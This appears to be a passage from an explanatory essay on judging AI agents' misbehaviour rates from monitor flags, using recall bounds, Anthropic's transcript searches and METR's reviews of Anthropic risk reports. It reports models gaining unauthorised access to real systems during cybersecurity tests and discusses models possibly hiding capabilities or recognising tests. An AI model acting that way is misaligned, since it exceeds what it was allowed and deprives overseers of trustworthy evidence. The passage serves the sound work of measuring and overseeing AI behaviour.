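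Phrases such as "safer than its predecessor" leave out these choices. In *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Ryan quotes Anthropic as explaining that the phrase means the model scored better on a set of evaluations somebody built. Anthropic gives the example of a model that refuses every question about suicide, which would do well on a test that counts refusals but would fail people who need help.

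Clearing an agent for deployment is the hardest use of flag rates, because the company needs an upper limit on all misbehaviour, including what the ensemble missed. If the ensemble flags none of 3,000 independent sessions, then by the rule of three its flag rate on such sessions is at most 0.1%, with 95% confidence. Dividing that limit by the ensemble's recall gives an upper limit on the true misbehaviour rate.

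| Recall is at least | True rate could be as high as |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.17% |
| 20% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 2% |
| Unknown | No limit |

*Catching One in Five* (2026) describes this situation in production, where a language-model judge checked agents that handled customer transactions. By one measure, the judge caught only about a fifth of the kinds of problem present. In one batch it flagged nothing, so the Rogan–Gladen correction could not give a useful estimate. For batches with some flags, the paper suggests that the true rate might be three to six times the reported one, but only as a rough illustration, because it measured recall over kinds of problem, not individual turns. The paper concludes that a flag rate near zero is uninformative about the true rate. This is slightly too strong, because the table shows that a clean result does limit the true rate when there is good evidence for a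 minimum recall. The paper had no such evidence for individual turns.

Even the 0.17% in the first row may be too high. In a million sessions a year, it would allow about 1,700 cases of misbehaviour. A company might accept that many unnecessary database searches but not that many fraudulent payments.

### When a search finds nothing

Whether people find misbehaviour depends on where and how they look. In July 2026, after scanning about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search had missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. The company noticed the omission in August while assembling transcripts for METR, and found a fourth incident in the missed transcripts.

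Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) for Claude to review. The search found all four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

This search is much better evidence than the July scan, mainly because it covers far more of the company's records. It also found the four known incidents, which shows that the two stages work together on similar cases. But by the reasoning behind the rule of three, four successes out of four are compatible with a recall as low as 47%, and all four incidents came from tests built by the same outside partner. The first stage would also discard any transcript of misbehaviour that showed no signs of internet access. The search therefore supports a claim about serious incidents involving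 the internet much better than a general claim that the models behave well.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic has also made the broader claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment is low. It published this assessment in August 2026 for Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2. According to the Japanese trade report *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ* (ITmedia), the company had rated this risk "very low" in February and raised the rating partly because of the models' behaviour in tests.

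Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) presents its case in a form similar to Kane's, as eight numbered claims with supporting evidence. One claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which roughly means the ability to do harmful things unnoticed. Another is that the models are very unlikely to have severe, undiscovered misalignment that affects their behaviour generally. Anthropic also claims that monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent catastrophe from several other forms of misalignment. It lists as limitations that its models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes and may recognise tests more often than it believes.

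METR staff assessed this case in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). As a best guess, they agreed that the risk was low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

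Jurkovic and colleagues weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk, so the lack of detected catastrophic misalignment couldn't support the conclusion. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public report also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

What a reviewer should conclude from a pass depends on how good the tests are at catching a dangerous model. Suppose a safe model would pass the company's tests 95% of the time, and a reviewer initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the model being tested is dangerously misaligned. If a dangerous model would pass 80% of the time, a pass lowers the reviewer's estimate only to 8.6%. If a dangerous model would pass just 5% of the time, a pass lowers it to 0.6%.

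Evidence about capabilities partly avoids this problem. If a model can't carry out a catastrophic plan, the conclusion holds even if the tests missed bad intentions. But a model might hide its abilities, and the next model may be more capable. OpenAI similarly notes that evidence that justified confidence in one generation of its models may not be enough for the next.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, although the reviewers say that it redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had tested the monitors themselves.

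METR had taken a similar position on an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. In a March review, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. It doubted that Anthropic's alignment assessment was sensitive enough, because the model might have recognised the tests and the assessment had missed some minor misbehaviour that was discovered elsewhere. METR was more confident in its conclusion because the public had already used the model for weeks without major incidents.

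That last piece of evidence is also an absence of detected misbehaviour, but it is more informative. Major public incidents are hard to overlook, so recall for them is probably high. This evidence is much less informative about harm that stays hidden or takes months to appear.

### Reaching a decision without perfect labels

Companies can reasonably reply that they can't wait for perfect labels. While they postpone a decision about a new agent, the old agent or people do the work, and both make mistakes too. METR's reviews show that reviewers can reach a useful verdict from poor evidence, as long as they state how confident they are and why.

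A sensitivity analysis makes this more systematic. The company gives each unknown quantity a plausible range, checks whether the verdict holds across those ranges, and finds where it would change. Suppose the company has reviewed no flags from agents A and B, and knows only that each agent's false positive rate is between 0.5% and 1.5%. If recall is 60%, A's true rate is between about 0.9% and 2.5%, and B's is between 0 and 1.2%. These ranges overlap, so either agent could be worse.

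The company might have better evidence about the difference between the two false positive rates than about either rate. If both agents did the same benign tasks, and A's false positive rate exceeds B's by at most 0.5 points, then A is worse throughout the range, because the gap in flag rates is 0.8 points. This holds only if recall is the same for both agents. If recall could be as high as 80% on A and as low as 40% on B, the order could reverse again.

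Reviewing the flags makes the verdict much more secure. If reviewers confirm 51 of 100 flags for A and 17 of 100 for B, the confirmed rates are 1.02% of A's sessions and 0.20% of B's. A's rate is five times B's, or between about three and eight times allowing for sampling error. If recall on one agent is at most twice recall on the other, even the bottom of that range supports the conclusion that A misbehaves more often than B on these tasks. The company still wouldn't know either agent's true rate.

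The same approach can support a limited clearance. Suppose the company will accept a new agent if it commits minor permission breaches in less than 1% of sessions, and the ensemble flags 0.4% of a large sample. Even if every flag is correct, the true rate is below 1% if recall is above 40%. The company therefore doesn't need to know the false positive rate and can focus on whether recall could be as low as 40%. If planted and reviewed cases both put recall on such breaches well above that, the company can clear the agent for those tasks until the model or its tools change.

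The ranges have to come from evidence, and the company should set them before it sees which agent they favour. For kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has tested, the range for recall has to include zero, so no flag rate can put an upper limit on how often the agent misbehaves in those ways. For those kinds, the company would have to rely on enforced limits on what the agent can do, such as blocking outside email.
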